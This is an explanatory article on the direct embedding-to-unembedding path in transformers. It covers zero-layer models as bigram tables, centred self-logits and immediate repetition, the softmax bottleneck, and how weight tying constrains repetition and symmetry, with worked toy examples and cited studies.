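# How transformers copy tokens: the direct path from embedding to unembedding and its limits

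## What does a transformer with no layers compute?

The direct path is the shortest route through a transformer, the neural network design behind most large language models. Along this path, the word the model has just read influences its prediction of the next word without passing through any of the network's layers. Every transformer of the usual design has a direct path, and a single matrix product describes it. Language models often copy names, phrases and whole lines from earlier in the text, and the direct path is the simplest place where this copying could begin.

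The direct path is easiest to study in a transformer with no layers, where nothing else contributes to the output. We can derive the best possible behaviour of such a model in a few lines of algebra.

### From tokens to scores

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens. A token is a word, a part of a word or a symbol, and a model's vocabulary is the full list of tokens it can read and predict. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, according to the lecture notes *Transformers*. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the transformer the standard architecture for large language models. They treat it as a left-to-right predictor that uses the tokens so far to assign a probability to every token that might come next.

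Each token enters the model as a one-hot vector x, which has a 1 in the token's own position and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. The embedding matrix W_E has one column per vocabulary token, so multiplying it by x picks out the current token's column. That column has d entries, where d is the width of the model (12,288 in GPT-3), and training sets their values.

The column is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum that the model keeps at each position in the text. Every layer reads the sum and adds its own output to it. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) writes this as layer i turning h^i into h^i + F^i(h^i), where h is the stream and F^i is the function the layer computes. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, which does no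 processing itself but keeps what each layer adds for later layers to read, unless one of them removes it.

Layers come in two kinds. An attention layer moves information between positions. Each of its several heads assigns a weight to the current position and every earlier one, then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the current position's stream. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, also called a feedforward layer, passes the stream through a nonlinear function and "processes just one token" (Rose-Hulman lecture slides, 2025).

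After the last layer comes the unembedding, W_U, a matrix with one row of length d per vocabulary token. The dot product of a token's row with the final stream vector is that token's logit, its score as a candidate for the next place. The softmax then turns logits z into probabilities:

p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

Only differences between logits count here. Adding 5 to every one of them leaves all the probabilities as they were.

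### A model with nothing in between

Remove all the layers and the stream never changes after the embedding. The whole model is then

logits = W_U W_E x

which Elhage and colleagues call a zero-layer transformer.

Suppose a made-up language has three tokens, "ha", "!" and "oh", and a model of width 2 has been trained on it. The embedding of "ha" is (1, 2), and the rows of the unembedding are (1, 1) for "ha", (0.3, 1) for "!" and (−0.8, 1) for "oh". When the input is "ha", the vector (1, 2) passes through the residual stream unchanged. Its dot products with the three rows are 3, 2.3 and 1.2. The softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, so the most likely next token is another "ha".

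One can also multiply W_U and W_E together once and reuse the product. It is a square table with a column for every current token and a row for every possible next token, so running the model amounts to looking up a column. In the example, the "ha" column holds 3, 2.3 and 1.2. Its entry for "ha" itself lies on the table's diagonal and is called the self-logit of "ha", the score for a token following itself. Nothing in the architecture makes diagonal entries large. Although W_U is called the "unembedding", Elhage and colleagues warn against expecting it to be the inverse of W_E. An inverse would return the current token, but the model's task is to predict the next one.

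### The best it can do

A bigram is a pair of adjacent tokens, and bigram statistics measure how often one token follows another in the training text. At best, a zero-layer model reproduces these statistics.

To see why, let N(i, j) be the number of times that token j follows token i in the training text, and let q(j|i) be the probability that the model gives to j after i. The model has only i to go on, so it has to use the same distribution q(·|i) at every place where i occurs. Training minimises the negative log-probability of the tokens that actually come next. Added up over the text, this loss is

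loss = − Σ_i Σ_j N(i, j) log q(j|i)

Each current token i contributes its own separate sum. Write N(i) for the number of times i occurs with a successor, and p(j|i) = N(i, j)/N(i) for the observed frequencies. The contribution of i then becomes

N(i) · [ H(p(·|i)) + KL(p(·|i) ‖ q(·|i)) ]

H is the entropy of the observed frequencies, which depends on the text alone, so the model can do nothing about it. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch between two distributions that is never negative and is zero only when they agree. The loss is therefore smallest when q equals p for every i. For the softmax to return p, the logits have to be

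(W_U W_E)_{ji} = log p(j|i) + c_i

where c_i can be any number, since a constant added to a whole column drops out. So the ideal table is the table of bigram log-probabilities, up to one free constant per column.

If "ha" in the toy language is followed by another "ha" 60% of the time, by "!" 30% and by "oh" 10%, the weights above are very nearly optimal. Their average loss after "ha" is about 0.90 nats (the unit of loss when using the natural logarithm), compared with 1.10 for a uniform guess among three tokens. No model that predicts from "ha" alone can average below about 0.90.

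Real models only approach the optimum. When a pair never occurs in the training text its log-probability is minus infinity, which no finite weights can produce. There is also a shortage of room. Everything passes through d dimensions, so the table has rank at most d, which means that its columns are all mixtures of at most d basic columns and cannot take arbitrary values. At GPT-3's sizes the table would have about 2.5 billion entries, while an embedding and a separate unembedding hold about 1.2 billion numbers between them. (Some models economise further and use one matrix for both jobs.)

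Elhage and colleagues connect this result to an older one about word embeddings, the vectors that researchers used to represent words before transformers. The popular program word2vec learned two vectors for every word, one for its role as a word and one for its role as a context, by training them to tell word–context pairs that occur in real text from pairs with randomly drawn contexts. It worked well, but what the dot products stood for was unclear. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, treated the product of the two sets of vectors as a single large table, set the derivative of the training objective to zero, and solved for the entries. For a word w and a context c they found

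w · c = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c)) ] − log k

where k is the number of random contexts per real pair. The first part is the pointwise mutual information of w and c: how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. For a related training method, noise-contrastive estimation, the same kind of derivation gives log P(w|c) − log k. Put the current token for c and the next token for w, and this is the zero-layer optimum again, with − log k as the constant that the softmax ignores.

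The parallel is close but not exact. Levy and Goldberg's contexts were the words on both sides of a given word, two in each direction in their experiments, whereas a bigram pairs a token only with the one that follows it. Their equations also assume vectors long enough to reproduce every entry of the table. With shorter vectors, training sacrifices accuracy on rare pairs to fit frequent ones better. The loss above favors the same tradeoff in a zero-layer transformer, because it multiplies each token's mismatch by N(i).

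### The same term inside larger models

Add one attention layer and no MLP, and leave aside biases and normalisation for the moment. Let x_n be the one-hot vector of the token at position n. The stream at n starts as W_E x_n. Head h gives position k the weight A^h(n, k), multiplies what it reads there by its own matrix W_OV^h, and adds the result. The unembedding then acts on the sum, and because it is linear it acts on each part separately:

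logits_n = W_U W_E x_n + Σ_h Σ_{k≤n} A^h(n, k) · W_U W_OV^h W_E x_k

Elhage and colleagues call this step path expansion. It turns a product, with one factor per layer, into a sum, with one term per route from input to output. They write it for all positions at once as

T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E)

where the factor to the left of each ⊗ describes movement between positions and the factor to the right describes what happens to the vectors. Id is the identity: nothing moves. The term with Id is the direct path, and it has exactly the form of the zero-layer model.

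Each attention term contains the matrix W_U W_OV^h W_E, the head's OV circuit, which specifies how attending to a token changes the scores of possible next tokens. The attention weights A^h depend on the text, so these terms can bring in tokens from any distance. In one example from the paper, a head at the word "in" attends to an earlier "keep" and raises the score of "mind". Many heads raise the score of the same token they attend to, which is how transformers copy from earlier text.

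With more layers, the expansion has many more terms, and MLP layers can't be expanded this way because they are nonlinear. The direct path is still present in either case. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the final stream is W_E x_n plus the outputs of all the layers, whatever those layers compute. Applying W_U to this sum gives W_U W_E x_n plus other terms.

In a large model, however, the product W_U W_E is not the bigram table. Attention heads can attend to the current position and MLP layers read the current token, so these paths also learn which tokens tend to follow it. Training adjusts the sum of all paths, so the direct path learns only the part of the bigram statistics that the others don't supply. Elhage and colleagues found that the direct path often helps with pairs that no general rule of grammar covers, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

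Sometimes the entries don't reflect which tokens follow which in the training data. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with attention and an MLP, using a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a width of 256. The largest direct-path weight from the token "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training set. They attribute such weights to compression, because thousands of tokens share 256 dimensions and some pairs get a high score as a side effect. This weight does little harm because the model's other paths outweigh it. By their measure, it affects the output about a thousand times less than the most effective weights from the same token.

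The bigram table may also simply live somewhere else. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) contains a construction in which the embeddings stay at their random starting values and a linear feedforward layer does the work. Its matrix is

W_F = Σ_i Σ_j log π(j|i) · w_U(j) w_E(i)^T

where π(j|i) is the bigram probability and w_E(i) and w_U(j) are the vectors of the two tokens. Random vectors of high dimension are nearly perpendicular to one another, so feeding in w_E(i) and reading out along w_U(j) recovers roughly log π(j|i), while W_U W_E on its own holds nothing but noise.

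Large trained models still seem to make something like the zero-layer prediction internally, but mostly not by the direct path. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, studied GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of openly available language models. They left each model's embedding and unembedding intact and searched for a small set of the other weights that would produce bigram predictions with the rest set to zero. If W_U W_E already contained the bigram table, no other weights would have been needed. But the match kept improving until the set reached roughly 10 million weights, regardless of model size, and the largest share of these weights was in the first MLP layer. In the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, a set of 0.17% of the non-embedding weights gave per-token losses that correlated at 0.959 with those of true bigram predictions, compared with 0.632 for the full model.

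### Two things called copying

"Copying" can mean two things for a language model. Immediate repetition means that the next token is the same as the current one, as in "very very" or "ha ha". Copying from context means predicting a token because it appeared anywhere earlier in the text, as when a letter opens with an unusual surname and uses it again a page later. The two can coincide. If a model continues "ha ha ha" with another "ha", it repeats the current token and also matches the earlier ones, so we cannot tell from the output alone which the model relied on.

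The only copying a zero-layer transformer can do is to repeat the last token immediately. Its prediction after a text ending in token a is softmax(W_U W_E x_a), where x_a is the one-hot vector of a. No other token appears in that expression, so the model makes the same prediction after any two texts that end in a, however much they differ before it.

The prompts "The password is swordfish. Repeat the password:" and "The password is marigold. Repeat the password:" both end in a colon, so a zero-layer model gives the same next-token distribution after each. A model that copies from context has to favour "swordfish" after the first and "marigold" after the second. If there are m equally likely passwords, each a single token, the zero-layer model's probabilities for them add up to at most 1. The average probability it gives the correct password is therefore at most 1/m, which is no better than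 guessing. More training or a greater width does not raise this limit.

The argument does not apply to immediate repetition, because the token to be repeated is the current token, which is the model's only input. But the model has a fixed rate of repetition for each token. It gives "ha" the same probability after one "ha" as after ten in a row, and it gives a second "had" the same probability whether "had had" would be correct or a mistake.

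The same reasoning applies to the direct path of a full transformer, because its term in the sum contains x_n and no other token. However, some models, including the one that Turner, Wu and Batson trained, add a position vector to the embedding, so the direct path contributes the same scores only if the two texts also have the same length. Most models also normalise the stream before the unembedding by dividing it by a measure of its spread, which depends on everything in the stream, including information from earlier tokens. Earlier text can therefore scale all of the direct path's scores up or down together, but it doesn't change how the direct path ranks the candidates.

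## How can such a model predict that a token will repeat?

In a zero-layer transformer, the probability that "ha" follows "ha" depends mostly on the self-logit of "ha". A high self-logit makes the repeat more likely, and a low one makes it less likely. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so a self-logit is only high or low relative to a chosen zero point.

### Reading a self-logit

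The three-token model above gave "ha" a self-logit of 3, and gave "!" and "oh" logits of 2.3 and 1.2. Adding 100 to all three would leave the predictions unchanged. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) proved in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* that two sets of logits give the same predictions only if, in each context, they differ by the same constant for every token. A raw self-logit therefore includes an arbitrary constant, and only its differences from the other logits affect the prediction.

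Subtracting the mean of each column removes the arbitrary part. Write z_ja for the score of token j after token a, and V for the size of the vocabulary. The centred self-logit of a is

s_a = z_aa − (1/V) Σ_j z_ja

For "ha" in the three-token model this is 3 − 2.17 = 0.83, and adding 100 to every entry in the column does not change it. The mean is convenient because subtracting the average row of W_U from each of its rows centres the whole table in one step.

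An invented language has four tokens: "the", "very", "good" and "ha". The table gives the probability of each next token, with its centred score in brackets.

| Next token | After "the" | After "very" | After "good" | After "ha" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.01 (−2.29) | 0.05 (−1.07) | 0.50 (+0.93) | 0.10 (−0.62) |
| very | 0.29 (+1.08) | 0.30 (+0.72) | 0.10 (−0.68) | 0.10 (−0.62) |
| good | 0.65 (+1.89) | 0.60 (+1.42) | 0.30 (+0.42) | 0.20 (+0.07) |
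| ha | 0.05 (−0.68) | 0.05 (−1.07) | 0.10 (−0.68) | 0.60 (+1.17) |

The scores after "ha" are the natural logarithms of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, minus their mean. The logarithms are −2.30, −2.30, −1.61 and −0.51, and their mean is −1.68, so the self-logit of "ha" is −0.51 + 1.68 = +1.17. After "the", the logarithms are −4.61, −1.24, −0.43 and −3.00, with a mean of −2.32, so the self-logit of "the" is −4.61 + 2.32 = −2.29. A zero-layer model with these scores gives a repeat a probability of 0.6 after "ha" and 0.01 after "the".

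A centred score compares a probability with the geometric mean of its column. The geometric mean after "ha" is 0.186, and exp(1.17) is about 3.2, so another "ha" is 3.2 times as likely as that. (The centred self-logits also add up to the sum of the centred table's eigenvalues, which is why some researchers judge a whole table by its eigenvalues.)

### How training sets the self-logits

Suppose for the moment that every entry of the table is a free parameter. Let P(i) be the fraction of positions in the training text where the current token is i. As before, p stands for the observed frequencies and q for the model's probabilities. The average loss is

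L = − Σ_i P(i) Σ_j p(j|i) log q(j|i), where log q(j|i) = z_ji − log Σ_k exp(z_ki)

Raising z_aa slightly does two things. It raises log q(a|a) at a rate of 1, through the first term. It also raises the sum in the second term, which lowers log q(j|a) for every j at a rate of q(a|a). Weighting each change by how often j follows a, the total is p(a|a) − q(a|a), and so

∂L/∂z_aa = P(a) · [ q(a|a) − p(a|a) ]

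Gradient descent moves a parameter against its gradient, so the self-logit rises while the model underestimates the probability of repetition, falls while the model overestimates it, and stops changing when the predicted probability equals the actual one. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) gives the same expression for language models in general, with the frequency of a whole context in place of P(a).

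In a long text that follows the probabilities in the table, about 42% of the tokens are "good", 24% "the", 18% "very" and 16% "ha". An untrained table of zeros gives every next token a probability of 0.25. The gradient on the self-logit of "ha" is 0.16 × (0.25 − 0.60), or about −0.06, so training raises that logit. For "the", the gradient is 0.24 × (0.25 − 0.01), or about +0.06, so training lowers that logit by about as much.

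In a real vocabulary, training can raise a self-logit quickly but lowers one only slowly. With 50,257 tokens, an untrained table gives each token a 0.00002 probability of repeating. The gradient on the self-logit is then about −0.5 × P(a) for a token that repeats half the time, but only 0.00002 × P(a) for one that never repeats, and the latter shrinks further as the self-logit falls. The self-logit of a token that never repeats also behaves like the thousands of other scores in its column for pairs that never occur, so it need not stand out from them.

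The factor P(a) slows learning for rare tokens. Under plain gradient descent, if the error is the same, a token that appears once in a million tokens gets an update one ten-thousandth the size of the update for a token that appears once in a hundred.

The derivation still holds if we add a free table to a full transformer's logits and ignore normalisation, except that q(a|a) becomes the average probability of repetition over all the places where a is the current token. Training stops changing the self-logit once this average is right, so the direct path contains only what the other paths leave over, the "residual" that Elhage and colleagues describe.

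### Three bars for copying

Whether a high probability of repetition counts as "copying" depends on what we compare it with. The weakest test is whether the probability exceeds the uniform rate, 1/V, at which a model guessing at random would repeat. A stricter test is whether it exceeds the token's base rate, P(a), so that seeing a makes another a more likely than usual. The strictest test is whether a is the top prediction after itself.

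In the four-token language, the uniform rate is 25%. "The" follows itself 1% of the time, which is below both the uniform rate and its base rate, and it is not the top prediction after itself. "Good" follows itself 30% of the time, which is above the uniform rate but below its base rate of 42%, so one "good" makes another less likely than usual. "Very" also follows itself 30% of the time, well above its base rate of 18%, but the top prediction after "very" is "good". "Ha" is the only token that follows itself more often than both the uniform rate and its base rate and is also the top prediction after itself.

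The sign of the centred self-logit doesn't settle any of these comparisons. The self-logit of "good" is positive although "good" falls short of its base rate. Even the uniform rate lies above zero on the centred scale, because the geometric mean of a column can never exceed 1/V. We can write the relation exactly:

s_a = log [ V · q(a|a) ] + KL(u ‖ q(·|a))

where u is the uniform distribution and KL is again the measure of mismatch. The second term is small with four tokens, 0.30 for the "ha" column. With a large vocabulary it can be several nats. Imagine a token with 1,000 plausible successors that share 99% of the probability, while the other 49,257 tokens of the vocabulary share 1%. If this token followed itself once in a million times, about twenty times less often than the uniform rate, its centred self-logit would still be about +1.4. That is higher than the +1.17 for "ha".

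The base-rate bar is usually the most informative of the three. The logarithm of p(a|a)/P(a) is the pointwise mutual information of a token with itself, the same quantity that Levy and Goldberg found in word2vec. But a token can also clear this bar without any tendency to repeat. Suppose each digit is a token. In a long number with random digits, a 7 follows a 7 about one time in ten, while far fewer than a tenth of the tokens in ordinary prose are 7s. The 7 clears its base rate because a digit makes every digit more likely, including itself.

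### Immediate repetition in real text

The gradient depends on p(a|a), so we want to know how often real text repeats a token immediately. Published counts are scarce, but *Co-Occurrence Patterns in the Voynich Manuscript* (Timm, 2016) provides one. It compares the manuscript, a medieval book in an undeciphered script, with texts in known languages by counting how often a word matches the words at various positions before it.

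In the Arabic Quran, a word matches the word just before it 0.01% of the time. It matches the word two places back 0.26% of the time, and the words at most positions nine lines earlier between 0.19% and 0.28% of the time. The rates at distant positions roughly estimate how often two words would match if neither affected the other, so immediate repetition is on average about 25 times rarer than the words' base rates would produce. Timm reports similar results for English and Latin poetry, and interprets the Quran's figure as an example of a general tendency to avoid using the same word twice in a row. In the Voynich manuscript, nearly 1% of consecutive words match, which is about the same rate as at other nearby positions.

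The Quran's 0.01% also shows that the uniform rate is a low bar. For a vocabulary of 50,257, the uniform rate is 0.002%, so text with a repeat rate of 0.01% would be at five times the uniform rate but still far below the base rate.

Repetition at a slightly greater distance is common. *Beyond word frequency* (2009) measured the gaps between successive uses of a word and compared them with the gaps expected if the word appeared at random at a constant rate. Very short and very long gaps were both more frequent than expected, meaning that words come in bursts. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) reports that 49% of the next tokens in human text had already appeared in the preceding 128 words. A mechanism that copies from context could therefore improve many predictions, while the direct path uses only the previous word, the one word that the next word in these texts tends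 not to repeat.

Whole sentences seldom repeat back to back. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) report a rate of 0.02% in Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia text with over 100 million words. They also measured how often single words repeat consecutively, but show that rate only in a chart.

Word counts also miss the places where immediate token repetition should be most frequent: blank lines, runs of digits, rows of dashes, and word pieces such as the two halves of "haha". There seem to be no published token-level counts of repeated newlines, repeated digits or doubled words like "had had". Such counts would also depend on the tokeniser, since a double newline is not a repetition if the tokeniser encodes it as a single token. So it is fairly safe to say that most ordinary words should have low self-logits, but much harder to say which tokens should have high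 ones.

### What a narrow model cannot store

So far we have assumed that each entry of the table can be set independently. In a real model, each entry is a dot product, z_ja = u_j · e_a, where u_j is the row of W_U for token j and e_a is the embedding of token a. Both vectors have d components, and d is usually far smaller than V.

Yang and colleagues called this limit the softmax bottleneck. They arranged the true log-probabilities in a matrix A, with one row per context and one column per next token. They proved that if d is smaller than rank(A) − 1, the model must get the distribution wrong for at least one context, however powerful the network that computes the context vectors. (The 1 is subtracted because adding a constant to every logit in a row leaves the probabilities unchanged, and such constants can change the rank by at most one.) For a zero-layer model the contexts are single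 tokens, so A is the bigram table and its rank can be as high as V. The four-token table above needs a width of 3, so a model of width 2 can come close to it but not match it exactly.

What low rank forbids is easiest to see in a small case. Suppose that the output vectors for "cat" and "cats" differ in the same way as those for "dog" and "dogs", so that u_cat + u_dogs = u_cats + u_dog. Taking the dot product with any embedding gives the same relation between logits, and the softmax turns it into

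q(cat) · q(dogs) = q(cats) · q(dog)

after every possible input. No embedding can then give "cat" and "dogs" 45% each and leave 5% each for "cats" and "dog". With V output vectors in d dimensions there are at least V − d − 1 independent relations of this general sort, with equal total weight on the two sides, most of them involving many more tokens. For V = 50,257 and d = 768, that makes 49,488.

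The practical effect of this limit is less clear. Yang and colleagues conjectured that the matrix for natural language has a very high rank, but could not prove it. They pointed to subtle effects of context. For example, "korea" is likely to follow "north" in an article on international politics but unlikely to in a textbook on American history. They also built a model that averages several softmax distributions, which removes the rank limit. On the Penn Treebank, a standard test collection, it lowered perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) from 57.3 to 54.4.

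That remedy fared worse in a recent transformer with 142 million parameters. Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Onóna*, tried it with two softmax components, and the loss ended slightly higher than with an ordinary output layer. Their own design, which mixes two output tables, lowered the loss by 0.02 nats, though each figure comes from a single training run. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) tested the conjecture more directly, by fitting the best possible low-rank logits to next-token frequencies counted in training text. A rank of 2,560 was enough for a good fit on its sample of contexts, and a trained transformer of that width did not use all of its available capacity. The bottleneck exists mathematically, but these results give little reason to think it causes most of a model's errors.

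### Why repetition is cheap to store

Written as a table, the rule "predict the same token again" is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its rank is V, and the best table of rank 768 captures only 1.5% of it, measured by squared error. A narrow model doesn't have to reproduce this table to follow the rule, though, because softmax only requires each diagonal entry to be well above the others in its row.

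In principle, two dimensions are enough to predict that a token will repeat. Godey and Artzi place the output vectors of all tokens at different points on a circle and point the input vector at the desired token. That token then has the highest score, and lengthening the input vector raises the token's probability from 1/V to arbitrarily close to 1. A model can therefore predict repetition if each embedding points at its own token. But with 50,257 tokens spaced evenly around the circle, neighbours are so close that an embedding needs a length of more than 100 million for its token's logit to exceed theirs by one nat.

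With more dimensions the lengths become reasonable. Give each token a random direction r_a, a vector of length 1, and use it as the token's row in W_U. Use s · r_a as its embedding. The self-logit is s, since r_a · r_a = 1, and every other token j scores s times the overlap r_j · r_a. Random directions in d dimensions have overlaps that average zero and are typically about 1/√d in size, which is 0.036 for d = 768. The chance that an overlap exceeds some value t is at most about exp(−d t²/2), so among V other tokens we expect no more than V · exp(−d t²/2) to exceed it. Setting this number to 1 gives an estimate of the largest:

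t ≈ √(2 ln V / d)

For V = 50,257 and d = 768, this is 0.17, so the highest-scoring other token scores about a sixth as much as the token itself.

This estimate compares one token with all the others. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, derived the largest overlap among all pairs, which is close to √(4 ln V / d), or about 0.24 here. Even for the pair with the largest overlap, the self-logit is over four times the other token's score.

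If the other 50,256 tokens all scored zero, the repeated token would need a self-logit s of about ln V, or 10.8, to have a 50% probability. Each of the other tokens would add 1 to the softmax denominator and the repeated token would add exp(s), so the odds would be even when exp(s) equaled the others' total. The small overlaps increase that total by about 8%, which lowers the probability to 48%. A self-logit of about 15.6 raises it to 99%. In the four-token language, a self-logit of 1.17 was enough for 60% because there were only three other tokens.

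Each token can have its own s, and a negative value discourages repetition in the same way that a positive one encourages it. The whole diagonal therefore takes only V adjustable lengths, once the directions are in place. (This assumes that the model can choose r_a and s · r_a separately, which it cannot do if one matrix has to serve as both embedding and unembedding.)

Storing other successors is harder. To make ten tokens likely after a, one could add their ten directions together, each multiplied by 10.8. Because the directions overlap, this produces errors of about 1.2 in every logit, enough to make a probability wrong by a factor of three. With a hundred successors, the errors grow to about 3.9, enough to make it wrong by a factor of fifty. A more careful choice of embedding can correct the errors for the most likely successors. Basri and Jacobs (2026) prove in *The Softmax Bottleneck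 Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* that even a random output matrix allows accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of top tokens. The model still can't store the full table, because at a width of 768 the two matrices hold only 77 million numbers.

A token a can never be its own top prediction if its output vector u_a is a weighted average of other tokens' output vectors. Its score is then the same average of their scores, so it can't exceed all of them, however long the token's embedding is. This can't happen if all output vectors have the same length and different directions. Godey and Artzi cite earlier work that found such tokens to be rare in language models.

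### Learning to repeat

A model that can represent a pattern may still fail to learn it. Godey and Artzi tested this with an artificial language they call SpamLang, in which each sequence is one randomly chosen symbol repeated. The current token is enough to predict the next, so a zero-layer model with the vectors described above would do very well. They trained a 30-layer transformer of width 576 on 41 million tokens of SpamLang, and varied the vocabulary size from 1,024 to 131,072 symbols.

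Learning became harder as the vocabulary grew. A model with 16,384 symbols correctly repeated the single symbol it was given to start from. A model with 32,768 symbols switched between symbols, and one with 131,072 produced mostly wrong ones. At the largest vocabulary sizes, no tested learning rate led to proper convergence.

They attribute this to a bottleneck in training. The error signal, q − p, starts with one number per vocabulary token. To reach the rest of the model, it has to pass back through W_U, which compresses it into d numbers. In GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3 and other trained models, they found that this step removes 95–99% of the signal's size. The remaining signal is noisy, although the number for the token that actually came next keeps the right sign.

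The gradient on the self-logit suggests that rarity may also contribute to the failures. In SpamLang P(a) is 1/V, so each symbol's share of the training signal shrinks as the vocabulary grows. The sequences were 64 tokens long, so with 131,072 symbols each one appeared in only about five sequences during training. The experiment kept the amount of text fixed, so it cannot separate the effect of compression from that of rarity. The model also had 30 layers, so its failures do not show how well the direct path alone would have learned the pattern.

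## What changes when input and output share one matrix?

Many language models use a single matrix of token vectors as the embedding and, transposed, as the unembedding. This design is called weight tying and is written W_U = W_E^T. The unembedding vector for "ha" is then the same as its embedding, so the direct path compares the current token's vector with every token's vector, including its own.

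*Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) traces weight tying to two papers from 2017, which found that it improved predictions and saved parameters in recurrent networks, an older type of language model. GPT-2 and Gemma use one matrix, while Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 use two. Qwen3 models use one matrix up to 4 billion parameters and two from 8 billion upwards. The saving matters most in small models. Tying would remove 25.8 million of the 70.4 million parameters in the smallest Pythia model that Lopardo and colleagues list, but less than 5% of those in Pythia-2.8B.

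### Every self-logit is a squared length

In a tied model, each token's output vector u_j is its embedding e_j. Without normalisation, the direct path therefore gives token j after token a the score

z_ja = e_j · e_a

and the self-logit is z_aa = e_a · e_a = |e_a|², the squared length of the embedding. It cannot be negative. An untied model can discourage a repeat by pointing a token's output vector away from its embedding, but a tied model has only one vector to point.

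This alone does not make repetition likely, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, "San" with the vector (1, 0) and "Francisco" with (3, 1). After "San", the logits are 1 for "San" and 3 for "Francisco", so "Francisco" gets 88% of the probability. The model doesn't favor repeating "San" because the vector for "Francisco" extends further in the same direction. But after "Francisco", the logits are 10 for "Francisco" and 3 for "San", so the model predicts another "Francisco" with 99.9% probability.

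The example illustrates two general limits on a tied zero-layer model without an output bias (a fixed number added to each token's score regardless of the input).

First, the token with the longest embedding always ranks first after itself. Let a be that token. The dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, so for any other token j

e_j · e_a ≤ |e_j| |e_a| ≤ |e_a|²

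The right-hand side is the self-logit of a, and the two sides are equal only if j has the same vector as a. At least one token is therefore its own most likely successor, even if the training text never repeats a token.

Second, two tokens cannot each rank the other above itself. If b outranks a after a, then e_b · e_a > |e_a|². If a outranks b after b, then e_a · e_b > |e_b|². Adding the two inequalities and moving everything to one side gives

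|e_a|² + |e_b|² − 2 e_a · e_b < 0

The left-hand side is |e_a − e_b|², the squared distance between the vectors, which cannot be negative. So at most one of the two inequalities can hold.

The same algebra gives a relation between probabilities:

[q(b|a) / q(a|a)] · [q(a|b) / q(b|b)] = exp(−|e_a − e_b|²) ≤ 1

An untied zero-layer model can predict the endlessly repeating text "tick tock tick tock" almost perfectly, even with a width of 1. In a tied model, the relation limits the sum of q(tock|tick) and q(tick|tock) to at most 1. The model does best by giving each a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.69 nats per token, the same as guessing at random between the two words.

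A tied zero-layer model without a bias also ends up repeating a single token if it always outputs its top prediction. When the current token is a, any token j that the model ranks above a must have a longer vector than e_a, by the first inequality above. Each new token therefore has a longer vector than the one before, until the model reaches a token that ranks first after itself and repeats it from then on.

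An output bias removes the first limit, because a large enough bias can raise any token's logit above the self-logit, but not the second, because the two biases cancel when we add the inequalities. Without a bias, normalisation that only rescales the stream leaves both limits in place, because multiplying a whole column of scores by a positive number doesn't change their order. GPT-2's final layer normalisation also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned shift, which acts as an output bias. Together, the gain and shift can let a trained model avoid both limits. A full transformer's layers can also do this by changing the stream before it reaches the unembedding.

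### The same score in both directions

Since e_j · e_a = e_a · e_j, the whole table is symmetric. "Obama" gets the same score after "Barack" as "Barack" gets after "Obama". The two probabilities can still differ, because each column has its own softmax total, Z_a = Σ_k exp(z_ka). But the totals satisfy

Z_a · q(j|a) = exp(z_ja) = Z_j · q(a|j)

This condition is called detailed balance. It implies that in a long sampled text, the frequency of each token a is proportional to Z_a, and any pair of tokens appears equally often in either order. For example, a tied zero-layer model produces "Obama Barack" as often as "Barack Obama". Adding an output bias changes the token frequencies but keeps this symmetry.

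Real text has many token pairs that appear mostly in one order, as did the invented four-token language of the previous section. In that language, "the very" makes up about 6.9% of all pairs and "very the" about 0.9%. An untied model of width 3 could reproduce that table exactly, but a tied model cannot at any width.

### Predicting repetition before training

An untrained zero-layer model with tied embeddings can already predict, for almost every token, that the same token will come next. The smallest GPT-2 has a width of 768 and a vocabulary of 50,257, and its embedding weights start as random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.02. The figures below are this report's own calculations for a zero-layer model of this shape, not measurements.

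The squared length of an embedding is about 768 × 0.02² = 0.307, so its length is about 0.554. Without normalisation, the current token's logit would be the squared length, 0.307, and the other logits would be close to zero. The current token would get a probability of 0.0027%, hardly more than the 0.0020% it would get under a uniform distribution.

Layer normalisation changes this completely. It subtracts the average of the vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation, and its learned gain and shift have no effect at the start. Dividing by 0.02 stretches the embedding fifty-fold, to a length of √768, or 27.7. The unembedding still contains the original vector, which points in almost exactly the same direction, so the self-logit is

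27.7 × 0.554 ≈ 15.4

The logit of any other token is a random number with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.55. The exponentials of these 50,256 logits add up to about 58,600, while the exponential of the current token's logit, 15.36, is about 4.7 million. The current token therefore gets 4.7 million out of 4.76 million, or about 99% of the probability.

GPT-2 also adds a position vector to each embedding. If this vector is random and as long as the embedding, the sum is √2 times as long as the embedding alone. Normalisation then shrinks the token's part by a factor of √2, so the self-logit falls to 10.9. Its exponential, about 52,000, is 47% of the new total. For roughly two-thirds of tokens, the probability lies between 35% and 59%, depending on the random draw. With a position vector half as long, the typical probability is 94%.

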